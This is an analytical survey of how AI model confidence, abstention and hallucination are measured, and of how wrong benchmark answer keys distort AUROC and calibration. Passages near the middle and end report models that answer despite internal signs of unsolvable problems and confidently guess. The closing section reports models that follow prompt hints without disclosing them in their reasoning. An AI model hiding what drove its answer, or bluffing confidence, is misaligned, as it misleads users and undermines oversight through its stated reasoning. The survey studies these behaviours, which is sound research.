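| Clean | 1 | 0.49 [0.47, 0.51] | 0.92 [0.86, 0.97] | 3 | 0.77 [0.58, 1.00] |
| Severe rotation | 1 | 0.50 [0.50, 0.50] | 0.98 [0.95, 1.00] | 4 | 0.92 [0.71, 1.00] |
| Severe compression | 5 | 0.88 [0.50, 1.00] | 0.96 [0.91, 1.00] | 11 | 0.75 [0.58, 0.90] |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 [0.50, 0.75] | 0.96 [0.90, 1.00] | 6 | 0.68 [0.40, 0.94] |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 [0.30, 0.70] | 0.95 [0.88, 1.00] | 8 | 0.62 [0.50, 0.75] |
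| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 [0.55, 0.83] | 0.91 [0.80, 0.98] | 26 | 0.67 [0.55, 0.78] |
| Mild low light | 1 | 0.39 [0.35, 0.43] | 0.96 [0.92, 0.99] | 2 | 0.96 [0.92, 1.00] |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 [0.43, 0.79] | 0.92 [0.83, 0.99] | 8 | 0.76 [0.55, 0.92] |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 [0.54, 0.80] | 0.62 [0.48, 0.75] | 58 | 0.54 [0.42, 0.66] |

In the ten milder conditions left out of the table, Qwen2-VL made 0 to 7 errors and SmolVLM made 3 to 13. Qwen2-VL's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, except in two conditions where the model made no errors and AUROC is undefined. SmolVLM's ranged from 0.62 to 0.92.

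On clean images, Qwen2-VL gave 99 right answers and one wrong one. Its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting errors, which means that about 91 of the right answers got higher confidence than the wrong one. A second error could have ranked anywhere, so this AUROC is little evidence that internal confidence is good for detecting errors in general.

The narrow interval reflects how much the right answers vary, but not how much the errors would. Ferdous used the bootstrap, which draws a sample of 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes AUROC. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results from 2,000 such samples. When the original 100 answers include only one error, each sample contains either copies of that error or no error at all.

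With only one error in each of two compression conditions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. Ferdous rightly warns against trusting those values, but also calls the advantage of internal over stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions with a single error each. Severe motion blur and severe loss of resolution provide better evidence for that advantage, because the model made seven and eight errors there and the intervals still don't overlap.

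Severe low light is the only condition in which both models made dozens of errors, and internal confidence was barely better than chance at flagging them. Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 77 points lower than on clean images, while its average internal confidence was less than six points lower. Its stated confidence flagged errors at least as well as its internal confidence, contrary to the study's main finding. An adjustment to stated confidence, fitted on clean images, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on those images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

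### The standard error of AUROC

The evaluator computes AUROC by comparing every right answer with every wrong one, counting a tie as half. With *n<sub>R</sub>* right answers, *n<sub>W</sub>* wrong answers and confidence *c*,

$$A=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

A model with 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones provides 19,600 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. But each error appears in 980 of them, so one unusual error affects all 980.

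Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error in 1982 that takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

Here *Q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that two random errors both get lower confidence than one random right answer, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that one random error gets lower confidence than two random right answers. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), where *A* is the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.80, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.667 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is about 0.711.

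| Errors | Right answers | Standard error at AUROC 0.80 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 99,980 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.015 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Adding 99,000 right answers barely narrows the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the errors. If two models each made 20 errors and had AUROCs near 0.80, those AUROCs would have to differ by about 0.17 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

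The approximations for *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> assume that confidence scores follow a particular skewed distribution. If the scores were skewed the other way, the standard error with 20 errors would be about 0.04 instead of 0.06, so the formula is useful for planning but not exact. For Qwen2-VL on clean images, the formula gives a standard error of 0.19, while the bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97 implies a standard error of about 0.03.

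### What abstention can gain near the ceiling

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. The evaluator withholds the least confident answers first and records the error rate among the rest (selective risk) as the share of questions answered (coverage) falls. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Risk falls quickly as coverage drops if wrong answers tend to have the lowest confidence, and the curve stays flat if confidence carries no information about errors.

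A model that answers every question with 98 percent accuracy has a risk of 2 percent. Suppose it withholds the 100 least confident of its 1,000 answers. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, about two of its 20 errors will be among them, and the risk stays at 2 percent. If ten errors are among them, the risk falls to 1.1 percent, and if 16 are, it falls to 0.4 percent. Good abstention thus leaves six fewer wrong answers than mediocre abstention among the 900 that remain. That difference might matter a great deal to a hospital, since the better model makes less than half as many errors, but a test of 1,000 questions can hardly distinguish the two models.

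When a model makes few errors, better confidence estimates can lower the area under the risk-coverage curve, a common summary of the whole curve, by only a small amount. For a model with error rate *ε*, the area is about *ε* when confidence is uninformative and *ε* + (1 − *ε*) ln(1 − *ε*) when it identifies every error. Going from uninformative to perfect confidence lowers the area from 0.020 to 0.0002 at 98 percent accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.09 at 60 percent accuracy, a drop about 15 times as large.

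Results from 20 models show how few errors there are to catch and how little accuracy abstaining can add. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave each model 524 questions, most of which the models got right. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, and these choices together gave four levels of confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.72, and withholding its least confident fifth of answers raised its accuracy from 92.7 to 96.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model at 95.0 percent, but its AUROC was 0.54 and it gained only 0.4 points from the same step.

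The coarse scale explains some of this. Among the 14 models whose confidence passed Cacioli's validity checks, those that kept nearly every answer tended to have lower AUROCs, because most of their right and wrong answers tied. Seven of the 20 models withdrew fewer than five wrong answers. Cacioli suggests that models above 95 percent accuracy may need 1,000 or more questions for a stable result, though even 1,000 would produce fewer than 50 errors.

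High accuracy also does not ensure that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 85 percent of the questions right, but 99 percent of the answers it withdrew were right and only 25 percent of those it kept were, so a filter that relied on its choices would have let through mostly wrong answers.

### Comparing models at matched coverage

Many evaluators combine accuracy and abstention into one number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate the problem with two models. One answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while the other answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. Over all questions, the cautious model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05 percent against 8 percent), and the bolder one gives more right answers (72 percent against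 4.95 percent). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the bolder model might also get 99 percent right if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was surest about.

Any single score gives abstentions a value relative to right and wrong answers. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the share of questions answered wrongly counts it the same as a right answer, and accuracy minus that share counts it as halfway between the two. A model can therefore change its score just by abstaining more or less often. Even abstaining at random reduces the share of questions answered wrongly.

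The fairer comparison is risk at matched coverage. If one model answers 70 percent of questions, the evaluator keeps the 70 percent of the other model's answers with the highest confidence and compares error rates. Zhang and colleagues then split the risk *r* at coverage *c* into its sources:

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\mathrm{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\mathrm{dis}}$$

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model's error rate without abstention. *G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of wrong answers that a method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

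They used this to study models trained to abstain. One training method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions zero. At matched coverage, its risk averaged 26.9 percent over three small models and three sets of factual questions, compared with 31.3 percent for a simple filter that withheld the starting models' least confident answers. The filter measured confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning. The two approaches were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, with *G*<sub>dis</sub> at 84.3 percent for TruthRL and 84.6 percent for the filter. TruthRL's lower risk came from getting more answers right.

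Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and then added a simple filter based on their internal activity. Mean risk was 1.5 to 9.4 points lower with this approach than with R-Tuning, UCPO and TruthRL, three methods that train models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL was the smallest and least consistent, with lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons.

The split was informative because all of these models made many errors. If a model with 98 percent accuracy withholds 10 percent of its answers, at most 20 of every 100 withheld answers can be wrong, so *G*<sub>dis</sub> cannot exceed 20 percent. Matched coverage makes the comparison fair near the ceiling, but there are still few errors to measure.

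### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading tests helps hallucination persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Because a guess might earn the point, a model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

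Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing a factual error. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Their review supports the claim about incentives but doesn't measure how much hallucination those incentives cause.

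Their proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to penalise wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score from answering of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90 percent it costs nine.

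A heavy penalty for wrong answers makes abstention affect scores even when models are almost always right. Two models that each answer 980 of 1,000 questions correctly would tie on plain accuracy, even if one abstained on the remaining 20 and the other got them wrong. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, the first would score 98 percent and the second 80 percent. But the penalty also magnifies the effect of chance variation in the number of errors, so the 95 percent interval around the second score would extend about 9 points either way.

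A fixed penalty also assigns a value to abstention, and Zhang and colleagues criticise merged scores for doing this. Kalai and colleagues partly avoid the objection by telling the model the threshold and comparing its accuracy and error rates across several thresholds. If the model responded well to each threshold, its results would trace a risk-coverage curve. It is less certain that models can do this, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to abstain are hard to steer by instruction.

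Calibration error can't replace these measures. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases in their discussion of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that always answers wrongly with 0 percent confidence has zero calibration error even though it hallucinates every time, while one that always answers correctly with 0 percent confidence has the worst possible calibration error even though it never hallucinates.

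### Hard and unanswerable questions

Evaluators can get more errors by choosing questions that models are likely to get wrong. An early example was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and suggested a score that penalises wrong answers.

Another approach is to ask questions that have no proper answer, so that any answer is an error. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Across 20 models, increasing model size did little to improve abstention. Training models to reason at length worsened abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves accuracy. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures may not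 hold for today's best models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to indicate this in their answers. However, unanswerable questions test a particular skill, and a model that can detect a missing number may still be unable to detect when it has recalled a date incorrectly.

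*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests the second skill with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics and an instruction to answer only when confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get fully right.

When the test appeared, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right and had the best main score, 4.8, because it made fewer wrong guesses. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth with a score of zero, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

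Accuracy soon dominated the main score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed that model's leading score of 13 mainly to its accuracy, since its hallucination rate stayed high. Accuracy also dominates the current version, which has 3,000 questions and dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting as the leader, with 79 percent accuracy and a main score of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12 percent of all questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent.

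The hallucination rate is no better as an overall ranking. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, ranks third at 8 percent. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1 percent. The rate also covers different questions for each model, because it excludes those the model got right. Many of the questions a small model fails are probably easy for it to identify as far beyond its ability, while a strong model's failures are more likely to involve facts it has partly learned. Comparing error rates when models answer the same share of questions would remove the advantage of answering less often.

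Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall index, so both are at least visible. The test is getting easier for the best models. Although the organisers removed saturated questions from the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of full marks on only about 630 of its 3,000 questions. At 98 percent accuracy, that number would be 60.

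### Do easy and hard tests rank models alike?

The hard tests show that the most accurate model is often not the least likely to hallucinate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability was also a poor guide. Llama 3.1 405B had a better main score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is newer and generally stronger. The researchers caution that their groupings may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

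Comparing easy and hard tests directly requires the same models and the same measure on both. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come close in *Know When You're Wrong*, using five small and medium-sized open models. Each model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No". The school mathematics problems in GSM8K were easy for most of the models, and the trivia questions in TriviaQA were harder for all of them.

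| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96.4% | 0.787 | 0.026 | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.9% | 0.801 | 0.045 | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.5% | 0.773 | 0.069 | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.1% | 0.686 | 0.121 | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.4% | 0.734 | 0.137 | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 |

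All five models had lower calibration error (ECE) on the mathematics problems, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the trivia. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would conclude that their confidence was more useful on the mathematics, which was the easier test. The tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so this doesn't show that harder questions make errors easier to flag. With the image models, errors were harder to flag in low light.

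GSM8K produces too few errors to establish which of its top three models is best at flagging them, or whether the order of those models really changes on the harder trivia test. Gemma 3 12B has the highest AUROC on GSM8K but only the third highest on the trivia. The top three models on GSM8K are within 0.03 of each other, while Qwen3 30B's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 because it made only about 48 errors on the 1,319 problems in the standard test set. Some of those errors may also be right answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key, which would lower the AUROC of a model that was justifiably confident.

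## Wrong answer keys in easy and hard test sets

Accuracy, calibration and AUROC all depend on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. A label error is a question whose official answer is wrong, or that has no single right answer. Suppose label errors cause 2 percent of a model's answers to count as wrong when they are right. If the model scores 60 percent, these answers are a small part of its apparent errors, but if it scores 98 percent, it may have made no real errors.

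### Fifteen relabelled benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as saturated. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning clean enough that a perfect score should be attainable.

Several leading models answered every question, and people then inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. If the question was sound but the official answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. For example, one problem in SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the official answer was 2. If the question was flawed, they removed it, as with a GSM8K problem that mentioned ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

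This procedure saves a lot of work, because models tend to disagree with the key when it is wrong and with one another when a question is unclear. It misses any flawed question on which all the models match the key, so the counts are lower bounds. The table shows three of the benchmarks, with errors averaged over 24 models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Errors per model before | Errors per model after | Share of errors due to the test |
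|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SVAMP (elementary arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The paper's text gives 5 percent as the share of flawed questions in GSM8K, but its counts come to 27 of 300, or 9 percent. On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, flawed questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, they caused only 5 percent, because only 2 of the 270 questions were flawed and the models made about 20 real errors each.

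GSM8K had 27 flawed questions, but cleaning removed only about five errors per model. The typical model had given the official answer on the other 22 or so, perhaps because it read an unclear question the way its writer intended or had seen the answer in training. The shares in the last column could also be somewhat too high, because a reviewer who knows that a strong model failed a question may be quicker to call it ambiguous.

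Cleaning the test sets also exposed mistakes the models had made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 is a whole number. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20 percent of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85 percent of the time.

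### Newer models on elementary questions

The models in that study are nearly two years old, and the best of them already made only one error on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on a different set of 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 97.8 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4 percent. About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects.

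Each model answered every question six times, for 3,264 answers per model. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 72 of them wrong, but most of those came from roughly eleven questions that it got wrong on nearly every attempt. An evaluator studying how the model handles errors therefore has closer to a dozen independent cases than 72. A wrong official answer would produce the same pattern, so the official answer to each of those questions needs checking.

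Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, review the wrong answers, and it judged only 3 percent of them to be possibly correct or defensible. That figure is an average over strong and weak models, and the share could be higher for the strongest. If the 3 percent were spread evenly over the 18 models, each would have about nine such answers, which would be 13 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors.

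Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models hedged when they failed. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures reviewed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second judge found 26, 10 and 6 percent. The researchers didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so they rightly decline to conclude that hedging signals an error.

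### How label errors distort AUROC and calibration

Suppose that a share *φ* of the answers marked wrong are in fact right, and that the model is as confident in them as in its other right answers. When AUROC compares one of these answers with a right answer, the result is a coin toss. The measured value is therefore

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-\varphi)\,A_{\text{true}}+\tfrac12\,\varphi$$

With GSM8K's share of 48 percent, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.71. With SVAMP's 77 percent, it would be measured as 0.59, close to chance. A longer test with the same rate of label errors would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

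In the next table, the share of a model's answers that are right but marked wrong stays at 2 percent, while the number of real errors varies.

| Real error rate | Share of apparent errors due to the key | Measured AUROC when the true value is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.58 |

A model's true AUROC could stay at 0.90 throughout training while its measured AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.58. A developer tracking the measured value could wrongly conclude that the model was losing the ability to recognise its mistakes.

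These figures assume that models are as confident in mismarked answers as in right ones. Ambiguous questions might well lower a model's confidence, and then the measured AUROC would fall less. If right answers ranked above mismarked ones in confidence 75 percent of the time, the AUROC at GSM8K's share of mismarked answers would be 0.83 instead of 0.71.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that models are often confident in correct answers that the key marks wrong. The researchers used four datasets in which the task is to judge whether a text is consistent with its source. Four models judged 640 examples, and the researchers averaged their probabilities. Two of the researchers then rejudged the examples on which the models disagreed with the official label, without seeing either verdict. Depending on the dataset, 6 to 21 percent of the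 labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95 percent confident in a verdict that contradicted the label, the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. A calibration test with the original labels would have counted all of these confident verdicts as errors.

With corrected labels, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. AUROC here measures how well its probabilities separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones. This is a different task from flagging its own errors, but label errors distort both in the same way. The size of the gain is less certain because official labels that matched the models' combined verdict were left unchanged, so the corrections could remove apparent errors by these models but seldom reveal new ones. A smaller model trained on the datasets' uncorrected labels fell from second to eighth place out of nine after the correction.

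Label errors also make a model look overconfident. On the GSM8K sample, the models' average accuracy was 96.6 percent before cleaning and 98.1 percent after. A model with these accuracies and a mean confidence of 98.1 percent would show no overall overconfidence on the cleaned questions but 1.5 points of it on the original ones. Confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, so such a model could show at most 3.4 points of overconfidence on the original questions, and label errors alone would account for nearly half of that maximum.

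Wrong answer keys distort scores more when those scores punish confident errors. If a model gives a right answer with 99 percent confidence and the key marks it wrong, the squared error is 0.98 instead of 0.0001. Ten such answers in 1,000 would raise the Brier score by about 0.01, which is twice the difference in score between the imaginary model whose confidence identified all its errors and the one that always stated 98 percent.

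### Test sets built from model failures

Developers often respond to a saturated benchmark by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. This supplies plenty of apparent errors, but some may come from wrong official answers rather than hard questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how many label errors such a filter keeps in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

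The study needed a reliable answer key for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had produced one in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by training seven annotators to draw boxes around the objects a person notices when first viewing an image and name them. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images showed objects from several categories, and that 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

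Guo's rules for counting errors and setting aside unclear images gave an overall share of wrong labels of 11.1 percent. Guo then filtered the images with 103 publicly available image classifiers. The table shows five of the results.

| Rule for keeping an image | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 11.1% |
| One older classifier fails | about 25% | 28% |
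| Four models fail (the rule behind a test set called ImageNet-D) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels fail | 3.8% | 61% |
| One model fails on all 324 zoomed crops (the rule behind ImageNet-Hard) | 3.3% | 53.6% |

The share of wrong labels among the kept images, *θ*, follows from three other quantities:

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here *π* is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the filter, and *f* is the share of all images that pass it. In a typical batch of 1,000 images, 111 have wrong labels and 889 have right ones. If the filter keeps only images on which all 66 classifiers fail, about 23 of the 111 and 15 of the 889 remain. Wrongly labelled images are about twelve times as likely to pass the filter as correctly labelled ones.

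Many of the 15 are also poor examples of hard images, because they show several objects and a classifier may have named an object other than the labeled one. A developer of a hard test wants correctly labeled images that show a single object and that every classifier got wrong. Only 11 percent of the images that passed this filter met all three criteria.

Guo fitted a curve to the results of 462 filters. Each time the number of images kept was halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. When Guo filtered the same images with two other families of models, the curve's predictions were off by 2.4 points on average.

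The curve, which was fitted on ImageNet, also applied to VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with ten human answers each. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19 percent had disputed answers. Among the questions that six vision-language models all failed, 66 percent did. The curve predicted the disputed share with an average error of 1.6 percentage points over 27 filters. A disputed answer may still be right, so this shows that filtering raises the share of disputed answers, but not that it raises the share of wrong ones.

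On two other image sets, strict filters kept more label errors than the curve predicted. One was CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are so easy that the study's best classifier got only 0.8 percent of images wrong. Its labels are also wrong on only 0.8 percent of images, but mislabelled images made up about half of the 13 to 36 that passed the strictest filters. Guo suggests that these classifiers seldom fail on correctly labelled images, so there are few real failures among the label errors. Developers who filter an easy test with near-perfect models to build a hard one face the same problem.

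Filtering need not leave a high rate of label errors if people check the result. For ImageNet-A, another set built from model failures, annotators chose clear images of single objects from those that passed the filter. One annotator who relabelled a sample for Guo found 10 percent of the labels wrong, with an interval from 5 to 16 percent. That error rate is no higher than ImageNet's.

Volkov and colleagues had given a less favourable estimate, that label error rates in six test sets derived from ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, were 1.7 to 5.8 times those of comparable ImageNet images. They took images on which two strong models agreed and counted how often the agreed answer contradicted the label. This method assumes that the two models are equally likely to share a mistake on either set. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the highest ratio, because its images were chosen to mislead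 models. Their minimum of 433 wrong labels among its 7,500 images, or 5.8 percent, is compatible with Guo's estimate.

### Correcting ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images, about half of them from ImageNet. Its developers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were faulty. Guo checked 5,464 of the ImageNet images against the new annotations and found that the benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32 percent of them. A single annotator found wrong labels on 41 percent of 143 images from the other sources, which include sketches.

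Correcting the labels had little effect on the best model's score. When Guo accepted only the categories that annotators had found in each image, and left out images where they found none, the model's accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The interval for the change runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so there may have been no real gain. A more lenient rule, which accepted both the new labels and the old ones, raised the score by 8 points. That rule can't lower a score, because it still gives credit for matching an old label even when the object isn't in the image.

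Accuracy changed by only one point under the stricter rule, but far more answers changed grade. The rule turned 26 percent of the model's errors into right answers and 13 percent of its right answers into errors, or about nine and eight of every 100 answers, respectively. These changes nearly cancel out in accuracy but not in AUROC, which depends on which answers are marked wrong.

If *ψ* is the share of answers marked right that are in fact wrong, and confidence depends only on whether an answer is truly right, the formula for AUROC becomes

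$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-\varphi-\psi)\bigl(A_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

With the two shares from ImageNet-Hard, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.74. An evaluator who saw accuracy change by one point might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the old labels were also good enough for studying confidence.

The direction of the distortion is less certain for models trained on ImageNet, which may have learned its labelling patterns. If such a model confidently repeats a wrong label, the original key scores the error as correct, and the measured AUROC may be too high. Results from Volkov and colleagues fit this explanation. With their corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, the most accurate of the models trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05.

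### Audits of hard questions for language models

Kelly and colleagues also built their elementary exam from questions that models had failed. A question qualified only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, a mild filter compared with Guo's strictest. They then wrote variants of each question, which produced 315 groups of related questions, and dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of four people could solve the original question. An audit of the remaining 251 groups removed 115, or 46 percent, for ambiguity, wrong official answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

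The number of flaws reviewers find also depends on what they examine. Before the audit, a reviewer checked the 248 wrong answers that people gave to the original questions and attributed only four to a flaw in the question or its official answer. Some of the 115 groups failed the audit because of their variants, which those people never saw, but the contrast suggests that checking only wrong answers can miss many faulty questions.

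Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by ten points, compared with one point on ImageNet-Hard. The exam's organisers also selected questions that models had failed, which may explain some of the difference. If several leading models failed a question with a wrong official answer, similar models are unlikely to have earned credit by matching that answer. Corrections could then add many right answers while removing few.

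Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for suspicious questions without reading them. They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and had each model answer every question 20 times. Stronger models should generally do at least as well as weaker ones on each question, so the method flags any question where they do worse by more than chance would explain. This can happen if the official answer is wrong and only the weaker models sometimes choose it.

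Hu and colleagues repeated this with three different groups of models. The method flagged 48 to 58 percent of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 4 to 8 percent of the competition problems in MATH. It flagged 4 to 28 percent of the questions in GSM8K, depending on the models.

These figures don't show that half of GPQA's official answers are wrong. The Qwen models in two of the groups were small (at most 32 billion parameters), and a weak model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. A somewhat stronger model that always picks a tempting wrong option would do worse, even if the key is correct. Lucky guesses are much less likely on mathematics problems without options. Hu and colleagues found faults in the content or scoring of some flagged questions, but they treat a flag only as a reason for a person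 to inspect the question.

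## Whether models disclose hints on MMLU and GPQA

Wrong answer keys affect a hint test less than a calibration test, because the evaluator compares the model's answer with the hint instead of the key. High accuracy is also less of a problem, because a model that gets every question right without a hint can still switch to a wrong option when the prompt points to it. An easy test can therefore produce many informative cases if the model follows hints.

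The results of two 2025 experiments seem to conflict on how difficulty affects disclosure. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* found that models disclosed hints less often on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on the easier MMLU. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then made the hints themselves harder to use and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that models nearly always showed how they had used them.

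### Which answers count

Chua and Evans (2025) illustrate the test in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* with a question about which culture built temple mounds and lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose Mississippian. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured Hohokam, the model switched to Hohokam. One response said that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the professor's choice deserved respect. Another said that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and never mentioned the professor. A judge model counts only the first response as disclosure, because it credits the professor.

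As before, only switched answers count. The disclosure rate is the share of them whose reasoning reveals the hint's influence.

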